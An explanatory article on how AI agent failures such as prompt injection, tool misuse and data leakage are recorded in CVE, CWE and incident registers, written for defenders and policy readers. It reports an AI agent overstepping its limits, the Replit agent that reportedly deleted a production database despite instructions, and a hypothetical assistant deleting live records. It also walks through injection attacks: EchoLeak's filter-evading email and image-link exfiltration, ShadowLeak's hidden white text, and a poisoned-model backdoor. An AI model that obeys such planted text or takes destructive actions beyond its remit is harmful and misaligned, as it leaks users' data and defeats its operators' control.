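# How AI system failures such as tool misuse and data leakage are recorded in security registers

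## What the registers are and which AI failures they are asked to record

In computer security, a register is any organised set of records of flaws, events or actions. Public lists give each known flaw in a product its own identifier, incident databases collect reports of things that went wrong, and logs record who did what and when on a computer system. The people who designed the older registers had ordinary code in mind, where a programmer's mistake lets an attacker do something the system's owner never allowed. Companies now also connect language models to their mailboxes, databases and code repositories, and these systems fail in less familiar ways, such as misusing a tool or including data in an answer to someone who had no right to see it. Such a failure may be recorded in a public list as a software flaw, in an incident database as an event, or in a log as a few unremarkable lines,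 or it may not be recorded at all.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps on a user's behalf, using tools that ordinary software connects to it.

Suppose a company uses an assistant to handle its customer support email, and an employee asks it to answer a customer's message about a late delivery. The surrounding software combines this request with the developer's standing instructions to form the prompt. It then adds retrieved content, here the text of the customer's email. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, such as a database query for an order number. The software runs the query with the assistant's credentials, which are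 the account name and password, or the access key, that the company has set up for it. The software adds the returned rows to the text, and the model generates the next step, perhaps a call to the email tool. This loop ends with an output, either a reply to the customer or a note telling the employee that the job is done.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the email and the database rows as one run of text, so it may treat the email as instructions rather than information. Text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction is a prompt injection, and it is indirect when it arrives in retrieved content such as an email or a web page. The database checks only the credentials, so it will run any query that the assistant's account allows, regardless of whose text led to it.

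*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026), a catalogue of public disclosures about AI agents, describes agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. It is still useful to distinguish model-level failures, whose immediate cause is the model's output rather than a defect in ordinary code.

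### The vocabulary, from a case without AI

MOVEit Transfer, made by Progress Software, is a web application for exchanging files between organisations. In 2023 it had a very common type of flaw, SQL injection (SQL is the language in which programs query databases). According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, SQL injection happens when code reads an input, checks it incorrectly for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the program expects a name can make the database carry out the visitor's own command.

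SQL injection in general is a weakness, a type of error that can cause flaws in many products. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection is number 89. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities.

The SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means outsiders can read the data, alter it, or stop its owners from using it. The flaw is listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures as CVE-2023-34362, and the public entry under that identifier is its CVE Record.

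An exploit is a way of taking advantage of a vulnerability. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, describes how the criminal group CL0P exploited the MOVEit vulnerability from 27 May 2023. The group used the SQL injection to plant a web shell, a small program that takes commands from outside, on the MOVEit server. The file was named human2.aspx, one character away from the name of a legitimate MOVEit file. The group could use the web shell to fetch stored files and create an administrator account for itself.

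Each theft of data from an organisation was an incident, an event that took place. The security firm Rapid7 (2023) traced thefts among its customers back to at least 28 May. Progress Software published a security advisory, a vendor's notice of a flaw and its fix, on 31 May, when roughly 2,500 installations were reachable from the public internet. The flaw that made the thefts possible received its CVE identifier on 2 June, at least five days after the first incidents.

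MOVEit could also log each download, recording the file's name, path and size, along with the IP address and username used. Investigators could use these entries to work out which files had been taken. Progress Software told Rapid7 that this logging was off by default, although customers commonly turned it on after installation. Customers who had not done so had to look elsewhere, such as in the audit table of MOVEit's database. Rapid7 also urged customers to save the log before wiping or restoring a machine, since doing either could destroy the evidence.

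### What each register counts

A vulnerability list counts flaws in products, so the MOVEit flaw has one CVE Record however many victims it has. Several organisations contributed to the copy of that record displayed by GCVE (2023), a European vulnerability database. MITRE, which assigned the identifier, wrote a prose description and put "n/a" in the fields for product, version and weakness type. CISA later added the affected versions, the link to CWE-89 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that turns a vulnerability's properties into a number. The page also marks the flaw as exploited, and one of its feeds lists ten connections to decoy servers on 4 July 2026, three years after the patch. The page does not show which companies were affected or what they lost, so that information has to come from another source.

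An incident database counts events, so its editors must decide when two reports concern the same one. The AI Incident Database, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, groups public reports into incident records, so ten news articles about one failure yield one incident. Editors differ on whether to record only events that have happened. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also includes hazards.

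An access log records individual actions, so a single theft may leave thousands of lines, one for each file, among many more from legitimate work. Someone needs other information to recognize that a line is part of an incident. The system's operator keeps the logs for as long as it chooses or the law requires, and outsiders rarely see them.

| Register | Who runs it | What one entry stands for |
|---|---|---|
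| CVE List | MITRE, with funding from CISA | One vulnerability in a product |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST, the US standards institute | A CVE Record, in some cases with NIST's additions |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub, the code-hosting company | One security advisory, mostly on open-source packages |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | One vulnerability, with its CVE identifier where it has one |
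| GCVE | CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg | One vulnerability, under a CVE identifier or one from GCVE's own participants |
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation | One event, with the public reports about it |
| Access log | The operator of the system | One action |

Most CVE Records are written not by MITRE but by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products; others are open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. A board sets the rules. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, a CNA of last resort handles flaws outside every other CNA's scope. The programme depends heavily on the US government. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement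 pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that it nearly ended in April 2025 after federal budget cuts, but that CISA provided eleven months of emergency funding and has since said it will continue the funding.

The NVD includes every CVE Record, and for years NIST aimed to add details such as a severity score and a product list to each one. There are now too many new CVEs to do this, with more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added these details only to records that meet its priority criteria, and it lists the others as "lowest priority" (NIST, 2026). An AI failure can therefore have a CVE Record and an NVD page without any analysis by NIST.

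Software does much of the reading of vulnerability lists. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) mentions scanners, security monitoring systems and tools that rank patches by urgency, all of which take in CVE data automatically. These tools can easily miss a flaw that has no identifier, which is a large part of why it matters whether an AI failure gets one. Incident databases have human readers, including researchers and people who design safety tests. People read logs mostly after something has gone wrong, when investigators need to establish what happened and lawyers need to know whom to notify.

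### One assistant, three failures

The support assistant described above can serve as a test case for all of these registers. It is hypothetical, but failures like its own could happen with today's products. The company bought the language model from one supplier and the connecting software from another, and set up the database account itself. The assistant can read the support mailbox, query and change the customer database, and send email. To save trouble, the company gave the assistant's database account permission to read every row and delete tables.

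In variant A, a stranger emails the support address a message with hidden white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to export the customer table and mail it to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message and sends the table to that address. This is an indirect prompt injection that leads to tool misuse, which is an agent's harmful or unintended use of a tool it was permitted to use. It is also data leakage, because the data reached a party not entitled to it.

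In Variant B, an employee asks the assistant to tidy up the database by removing old test tables, and the assistant also deletes a table of live customer records. This too is tool misuse, but it is a no-adversary failure because no attacker triggered it.

In variant C, a customer asks about her order. The assistant searches by surname, gets back the rows of two customers who share it, and quotes the other customer's address in its reply. The database allowed the search because the assistant's account may read every row. The result is data leakage, again without an attack.

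The first two variants resemble well-known cases. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues classify this case, EchoLeak, as a demonstrated capability, meaning a failure shown to be possible, because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. That was realized harm, meaning a real party suffered the consequences. Variant A goes further than EchoLeak because the customer table does leave the company.

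### Why these failures fit the registers badly

The software that runs a language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. MOVEit's record can sort versions into affected and unaffected, but suppose the hidden passage in variant A succeeds in 6 per cent of runs. If the runs are independent, a vendor who tries the reported attack five times has a 73 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.94 to the fifth power), and would need 49 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a fix has worked. The database account's permissions, however, are the same on every run, and anyone with access can check them.

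There may also be no faulty line of code to patch. Progress Software could repair MOVEit by shipping new versions, but in variant A the code that fetches the email, runs the query and sends the message works as its programmers intended. The model's supplier might train the model to resist such passages better, the maker of the connecting software might require a person to approve each export, and the company might narrow the account's permissions. Any of these would lower the risk, but each is a change by a different organisation to a different thing, and a CVE Record must be tied to a product. Variant C has the most conventional remedy of the three, because an administrator could restrict the account. But that mistake is in one company's own settings, so recording it in a public list of product flaws would do little to help other companies.

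Finally, the harmful action may be one that the agent was permitted to take. The MOVEit attackers needed no login, whereas in all three variants the database accepted valid credentials. MITRE's glossary describes authorization as determining whether an actor with a given identity may access a resource. In variant C, the database checks this for the assistant but never for the customer who receives the answer.

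Whether a permitted action can still reveal a vulnerability depends on the definition. The second half of the CVE Program's definition covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". According to MITRE's glossary, such a policy is generally implicit, in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Variant B arguably qualifies on this basis, since nobody at the company meant the assistant to delete live records. However, the first half of the definition refers to a weakness that can be exploited, and nobody exploits anything in variant B. One of the other definitions of "vulnerability" that NIST has collected covers weaknesses that could be "accidentally triggered or intentionally exploited", which fits variant B much more easily.

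This dispute does not affect the access log, which records both permitted and forbidden actions. In variant B it would contain the time, the account and the command that deleted the table. But the assistant uses the same account for every employee and customer, so the entry would not show who had asked for what, or what the model had read just before. To record that, the company would need an activity log, a time-stamped record of what the agent read, called, changed and returned, and under whose authority.

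## When an AI failure gets a CVE identifier

A failure enters the CVE List only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides that it belongs there, and that CNA is often the company that made the product. The CVE Program's rules for this decision, last revised in August 2026, distinguish between what a CNA must, should and may do. Most of the rules that matter for AI failures are "should" rules, so two CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about the same failure without either breaking a rule.

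A CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence, machine learning and cloud services among its examples. A supplier acting as a CNA therefore cannot refuse a report just because the flaw involves a language model, but it can refuse one for any reason that would apply to ordinary software.

### How a CNA decides

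Every CVE Record must name at least one affected product. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that have never been publicly available, which excludes software a company built for its own use. The support assistant is hard to classify because the company built it privately from parts that anyone can buy. A CNA could name the connecting software, or perhaps the model, as the affected product, but it could hardly name the finished assistant.

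The CNA must then determine that the product has a vulnerability. A behaviour with no security impact should not count as one. The rules give three examples of impact: an attacker gains access, a target becomes less available, or something else violates a security policy. The guidance on default settings and imperfect filters is also important for agents.

The August 2026 revision expanded the guidance on default settings. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly, or if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but not if an authorised user has changed the default in a way that is well documented or commonly understood. For example, giving every new assistant full access to the database may count as a vulnerability in the connecting software if the software does this by default, but probably not if an administrator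 at the company switched that access on.

Many AI products also include a filter to detect and block prompt injections, and all such filters miss some. Under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific mistake. A researcher who shows only that a reworded attack gets past the filter therefore has a weak case for a CVE identifier. The case is much stronger if the researcher can show that the attack then causes data to leave the system.

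If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no equivalent rule applies when the supplier determines that there is none. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should still assign an identifier, so that people have a common name for the "vulnerability-like" issue while they debate it.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right to decide first. If the flaw is already public, a refusal or 72 hours of silence passes the question to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide for itself and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another CNA to assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier sees no vulnerability, the person asking has to go through the dispute procedure, so publishing puts a researcher in a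 stronger position. Since August, a CNA also loses its right to decide first if the only way to request an identifier comes with terms that restrict assignment or publication.

These deadlines may be hard to keep. At a CVE Program forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort have to make decisions with incomplete technical information (CVE Program, 2026). These CNAs depend on suppliers to validate a flaw, and many suppliers already have more reports than they can handle.

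The CNA must also work out how many vulnerabilities there are. It should give separate identifiers to flaws that someone could fix independently, and one identifier to conditions that only cause harm together. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each must get its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and all must share one if there is not. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate identifiers.

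That last rule is hard to apply to language models. Thousands of applications may use the same model, which cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from the text of an email. A developer who believes tight permissions and human approval make such an application safe would expect a separate identifier for each application that lacks them. Someone who believes nothing makes it safe could instead ask for one identifier covering the model's behaviour in every application.

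Finally, the vulnerability has to be public or about to become public. A CVE Record needs a link to a public description of the flaw, and a CNA must reject an identifier if nobody discloses the flaw. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that other parties need to act on or assess. This is only a recommendation, so a supplier that finds a leak in its own product and quietly fixes it may leave no record.

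### Services that only the vendor hosts

Many AI assistants run entirely on the vendor's computers, so when the vendor fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix at once without installing anything. Under the CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules*, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) asked whether customers could install or control the software, or whether the problem existed only in an online service. Version 4.0 of the rules, from 2024, made assignment technology-neutral, as Board members explained in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

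A CNA can now assign an identifier to a flaw in a hosted service, and it must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if all known affected products are available only as hosted services. It must not use the tag if customers can also run an affected version themselves. Hosted services often have no version number that customers can check, but the CNA can use dates to identify what was affected.

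Whether flaws in hosted services should get CVE identifiers is less settled. Security teams treat new CVE Records as work to be done, and a record about a hosted service may give them nothing to do. In January 2025 the Board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). But a customer whose data may have leaked still has work to do after the vendor has fixed the flaw, such as searching its own logs and working out whom to notify. The wording of the rules favours assignment here, because the potential for significant harm is enough whether or not customers have to act. In June 2024 Microsoft announced a similar policy of issuing CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to install anything.

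### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program knows that its general rules do not settle AI cases. It has had an AI Working Group since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by Zafran, which sells vulnerability-management software. By early January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the programme's position for the Board to review. Board members wanted the group to explain its reasoning publicly as it worked, so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise.

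The group also asked its members in which specific cases they would assign an identifier. Later that month it reported what the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) call "surprisingly mixed results". The members had chosen to work on the question, so their disagreement is fair evidence that the rules do not settle it, although the notes do not list the cases or how many people took each side. Part of the trouble was that the group had not yet agreed on how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. A CNA can hardly name the affected product until it knows which of these it is dealing with.

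By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's minutes for 1 October list prompt injection and model deserialization bugs among the playbook's subjects. Deserialization turns a stored file back into working data. Some model file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands, so loading a model from a stranger may run the stranger's code. This is a familiar kind of software flaw, and the loading program is the obvious product to name in a CVE record. It is much harder to decide which product to name for prompt injection. The group generally thought that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

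Board members asked for more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also liked the idea of putting worked case studies on the CVE website. The programme does not appear to have published the playbook in the year since. The revision history of the August 2026 rules lists no change specific to AI, and the July forum covered flaws that AI systems find in other software. A CNA that receives a report of prompt injection today therefore relies on the general rules and its own judgement.

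### The dispute over models and applications

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should be kept off the CVE list. NVIDIA, a chip-maker that also publishes models and the software to run them, has an interest in the answer, but its argument is serious. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a static file. They do nothing until a framework loads them and an application controls who may query the model and what happens to its output. According to NVIDIA, most proposals to give a model a CVE identifier really concern a bug in that surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property that all such models have.

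NVIDIA uses two questions to decide whether a model failure should get a CVE identifier. The first is whether the model failed at inference, its intended function of producing outputs from inputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and remedy it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. An attacker with unrestricted access can try to copy any model, extract memorised training data from it or mislead it with crafted inputs. An identifier for each model would only restate that these attacks exist.

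NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is like the database in a blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a series of crafted queries and infers secret data one bit at a time from the application's responses. The database answers each query as its designers intended. The flaw is in the application that passed the attacker's text to the database, so the application gets the CVE Record.

This works well for assigning responsibility but less well for repair. A programmer can permanently fix an SQL injection flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection may expect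 a complete fix that does not exist. An application can still limit the damage, for instance by requiring a person to approve any email that contains customer data. NVIDIA's position holds under the CVE rules only if such measures amount to a secure way of using the model.

The two questions are also stricter than the CVE rules. NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This omits the second half of the CVE programme's definition, which includes the phrase "implicit security policy". The rules do not require a flaw to be unique to one product. When many products share vulnerable code, the flaw still gets one identifier, which covers them all.

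NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. Someone who plants malicious samples in the training data can give a model a hidden trigger, so that an image classifier, for example, mislabels any picture containing a certain mark. The poisoned weights are a specific file that users can identify and stop using, and NVIDIA accepts that this may warrant a CVE identifier, although it thinks supply-chain checks are often the better remedy. This is consistent with the rules, under which a CNA may treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, such as by adding a trojan horse or backdoor, as a vulnerability.

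Others worry that a flaw without an identifier goes untracked. Zafran, whose customers rely on vulnerability data, gives the example of a data-poisoning method that each researcher describes differently, which makes it harder for defenders to write detection rules, design mitigations or set repair deadlines. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security told the July forum that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. If so, an identifier can be useful before anyone has a fix, and under the rules CNAs are to assign one whether or not a fix is available. NVIDIA, by contrast, wants an identifier to lead to a remedy. Much of the disagreement comes from these different ideas of what an identifier is for.

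In 2020, Jonathan Spring and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, published a thought experiment in which machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They thought this could connect academic researchers, who already knew about many such flaws, with the people who run the affected systems. The same year, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, numbered VU#425163 in its own system, on all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, because an attacker can make them misclassify inputs. The note gives the problem a name that anyone can cite, but an administrator searching for affected software will find that it covers nearly every modern classifier, which is the sort of entry NVIDIA considers noise.

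Another option is to record AI failures in a separate register, which avoids the argument over what counts as a vulnerability. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives its own identifiers to failures of models and datasets, including problems such as bias that no CNA would accept as vulnerabilities. However, scanners and patching tools mostly look for CVE identifiers, so few people see an AVID entry unless they go looking for it.

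In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system marked about 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI, and two-thirds of those concerned traditional kinds of vulnerability. NVIDIA could cite this as a sign that the real flaws are in ordinary code, but the same count could also result if CNAs had mostly rejected other kinds of vulnerability or researchers had never submitted them.

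### EchoLeak, and a similar leak without an identifier

EchoLeak shows that an AI data leak can go through the whole CVE process. Researchers at Aim Security, an Israeli company, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adding these to the model's prompt. An outsider can add text to the material Copilot searches just by sending an employee an email.

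Microsoft ran a filter against prompt injection, so the researchers phrased the instructions in their email as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. They filled the email with passages on many subjects that an employee might ask about, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it. The instructions were to append the most sensitive information in the prompt to a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but not links in a less common notation, where the address stands apart from the text that refers to it.

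The employee would have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image in the same notation instead. A browser fetches images automatically, and the stolen data would be sent as part of the image's address. Copilot's web page only allowed images from approved sites, but these included Microsoft Teams, which had a function that would fetch another address on request. The data could therefore travel through Teams to the attacker's server. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email.

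Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, with a short description of it as "AI command injection". Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. The decision to issue an identifier was fairly easy under the rules because the product was on sale, an outsider gained access to confidential data, and Microsoft, as the CNA for its own products, agreed that this was a vulnerability. The filter's failure alone might not have been enough, but the overlooked notation and the detour through Teams were specific mistakes that engineers could correct, which made EchoLeak look much more like a conventional flaw than prompt injection usually does. Microsoft issued one identifier for the whole chain and assigned it to the application, where both NVIDIA and the AI Working Group would have placed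 it.

ShadowLeak, which the security firm Radware made public in September 2025, was a very similar attack on a different hosted product. It targeted Deep Research, an OpenAI agent in ChatGPT that can browse the web and read a user's Gmail account. Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked the agent to go through recent mail, it read the instructions, collected personal details from other messages and opened a web address containing those details. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have seen it on its own network. OpenAI had fixed the problem in August.

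ShadowLeak does not appear to have received a CVE identifier, although the rules do not obviously require treating it differently from EchoLeak. Both leaks affected a hosted product, let an outsider obtain private data without the user clicking anything, and became public. EchoLeak's chain included more conventional mistakes, which may have made it easier to classify, but the more important difference is probably that Microsoft had a policy of assigning CVE identifiers to serious flaws in its cloud services. After Radware published, a Root could have ruled on ShadowLeak if someone had requested an identifier, but few people had a reason to because the leak was already fixed.

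### AI developers as numbering authorities

AI developers are starting to decide for themselves which flaws get CVE identifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA has called for AI companies to have a bigger part in the programme. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. According to Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, its scope covers vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. The inclusion of services brings in products that customers reach only over the internet. The scope does not mention models, so Anthropic would have to decide whether a flaw in Claude's weights counts as a flaw in its software.

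Anthropic now decides first whether a flaw reported in its own products gets a CVE identifier. It knows these systems far better than any outsider, and it can publish a record on the day it discloses a flaw. It also has an obvious incentive to treat a prompt injection as ordinary model behaviour. Software vendors have had the same conflict of interest for as long as they have been CNAs, but they have seldom had so much room to argue about what counts as a vulnerability. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can publish the finding and let a Root settle the dispute.

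Much of the recent interest in AI companies as CNAs concerns flaws in other people's software, which the companies' models now find in large numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a trial arrangement for companies that want to assign CVE identifiers to these flaws. This research could add many CVE records without clarifying how to record a failure of the AI system itself.

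### Advisories without a CVE identifier

A supplier or open-source project can also describe a flaw in a security advisory without ever obtaining a CVE identifier. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many agent frameworks and connectors, a project's maintainers can publish an advisory. It receives an identifier beginning with GHSA and can name the affected package, the vulnerable versions and the fixed version. The maintainers can then ask GitHub for a CVE identifier, since GitHub is also a CNA. GitHub is one of the busiest CNAs, with more than 7,000 CVE identifiers published so far in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Before Anthropic became a CNA, GitHub assigned CVE identifiers for flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

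If the maintainers never request a CVE identifier, or GitHub declines to assign one, the advisory has only its GitHub identifier. GitHub's Dependabot service can still alert projects that depend on the vulnerable version, provided that GitHub has reviewed the advisory and the package is in a software ecosystem it supports. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws it has found and reported lists both CVE and GitHub identifiers, which suggests that neither type alone would cover every flaw.

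GitHub advisories suit code that people download. A hosted assistant has no package for GitHub to track, so the only records of a flaw like ShadowLeak may be the researchers' article and whatever the vendor chooses to publish.

### The three variants under the rules

Variant A, in which a stranger's email makes the support assistant send out the customer table, is the strongest candidate for a CVE identifier because an outsider obtained confidential data through a publicly sold product. The CVE record would most naturally list the connecting software as the affected product, provided that its normal settings let the text of an incoming email lead to an outgoing message without anyone's approval. If the software's maker is a CNA, it would be the first to decide whether to assign an identifier. If not, the report would go to another CNA whose scope covers the software or to a CNA of last resort.

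The maker could reasonably argue, however, that the company chose to give the assistant access to every row despite a warning in the maker's documentation. If the company had also switched off an approval step, a CNA would probably attribute the failure to the customer's risky configuration and refuse to assign an identifier. An identifier for the model is even less likely. NVIDIA would reject it, and the AI Working Group's draft also leans against it. Justifying one would require showing that no application can use the model securely, and a version of the assistant that needs a person's approval to send data is a strong counterexample. Even if a CNA did assign an identifier, the record would describe the software and omit the theft of this company's table.

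CNAs would be most likely to disagree about Variant B, the deletion of live customer records during a tidy-up, because the two halves of the programme's definition support different answers. The examples of security impact include a decrease in availability, and this example, unlike the one about access, does not mention an attacker. But nobody exploited anything, and most CNAs would probably call the deletion a malfunction or a consequence of the company's own settings. A CNA that gives more weight to the "implicit security policy" could assign an identifier, and an undecided CNA should assign one. The answer would change if the connecting software had promised to ask for confirmation before every deletion and the assistant had bypassed that step, because the CNA could then identify a broken security control.

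Variant C, where a customer receives someone else's address, should not get an identifier on the facts given. The company set up the database account itself, and its assistant was never publicly available. CNAs should not treat an authorised administrator's choice of broad permissions as a vulnerability. If the connecting software had instead created the account with access to every row by default, and its documentation had not mentioned this, the CNA should treat the default as a vulnerability in the software, because the software's other customers would be exposed to the same leak without knowing it.

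## How the underlying weakness is classified in CWE

When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) issues an identifier for a flaw, it normally also cites an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) that describes the type of mistake behind it. Programmers use these entries to avoid known mistakes, and MITRE counts them to find the most common ones. An AI failure is hard to classify because several entries may each describe part of it. In variant A, for instance, the model followed a stranger's instructions, the connecting software carried out the resulting tool calls, and the database account had more permissions than its work required.

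### How CWE sorts mistakes

CWE arranges weaknesses by how specific they are, from pillars, the most abstract, through classes and bases to variants. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a guide to the entries that matter for AI products, describes a class as typically independent of any language or technology. A base is specific enough for MITRE to offer ways to detect and prevent it, and a variant usually concerns one language or technology.

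CWE lists command injection (CWE-77) as a class-level weakness, in which a program builds a command partly from outside input and fails to neutralise the parts that could change what the command does. OS command injection (CWE-78), where the command goes to the operating system, is a base-level weakness. Eval injection (CWE-95), where the input reaches a function such as Python's eval that runs text as code, is a variant-level weakness.

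A CWE entry should describe the root cause of a vulnerability rather than its consequence. The theft of a customer table is a consequence that many weaknesses could lead to. CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised actor) is therefore usually a poor label for a data leak, even though its name seems to fit, and MITRE discourages analysts from using it.

Each entry has a status that shows whether analysts may cite it for a real vulnerability: allowed, allowed after review, discouraged or prohibited. Views and categories are always prohibited because they only group other entries. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a May podcast in which CWE staff discussed common errors in CVE Records, especially choosing broad or discouraged entries when a more specific one exists.

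Many vulnerabilities involve more than one mistake. In CWE, a chain is a sequence of weaknesses that together make an attack possible, and a CVE Record can cite several CWE entries. Citing several helps with AI failures, but the analyst still has to decide which mistakes belong to the product and which are only circumstances of the attack.

### The entry for prompt injection

Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in June 2024. MITRE published it that November in CWE 4.16. According to the CWE Program, it was the only new AI-related weakness in that version. CWE-1427 is a base-level weakness, classified as a more specific form of command injection, and analysts may assign it to real vulnerabilities.

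MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The mistake is in how the product constructs the prompt, which fits the view of NVIDIA and the CVE Program's AI Working Group that such flaws are mostly in applications. MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term for the attack, and adds that the attack may also exploit other weaknesses.

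One example in CWE is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two entry numbers, which the program inserts into a prepared sentence. An attacker adds an instruction to the second number and gets a pirate haiku about a parrot along with the explanation. The programmer can fix this by rejecting any input that is not "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because legitimate input has a rigid format, unlike a customer's email, which can contain almost any text.

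In the other example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its standing instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE suggests adding instructions that tell the model to refuse, but warns that developers cannot confirm the dangerous behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. It is safer to keep the token out of the instructions, so that the model cannot reveal it.

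To detect CWE-1427, MITRE recommends attacking the running system with known techniques adapted to it. A person or a program can interpret the results. Reviewing the design also helps, but works best alongside these attacks. MITRE lists no method for finding the weakness by scanning source code, as many tools do for SQL injection. Because outputs vary, testers should repeat each test several times. They should also test again whenever the developer adopts a new model or updates the current model's weights, since either change could make the product easier or harder to attack even if its own code stays the same.

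The entry has two limits that matter for agents. First, MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective and describes this partly as keeping out misleading or dangerous characters. That is hard to reconcile with its own observation that a model often cannot tell which language in a prompt is malicious. The hidden passage in variant A, for example, could be written entirely in polite, correctly spelled English.

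The second limit is that the entry may not fit indirect prompt injection. In the extended description, MITRE treats external sources that feed a prompt, such as Wikipedia, as potentially malicious. But in its mapping advice, MITRE warns that a different entry may be needed when a product generates prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". MITRE gives the same caution for jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to bypass its restrictions, and for sensitive information that a developer inadvertently puts in a prompt. It does not name the entry to use instead.

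### The entry for unchecked output, and newer additions

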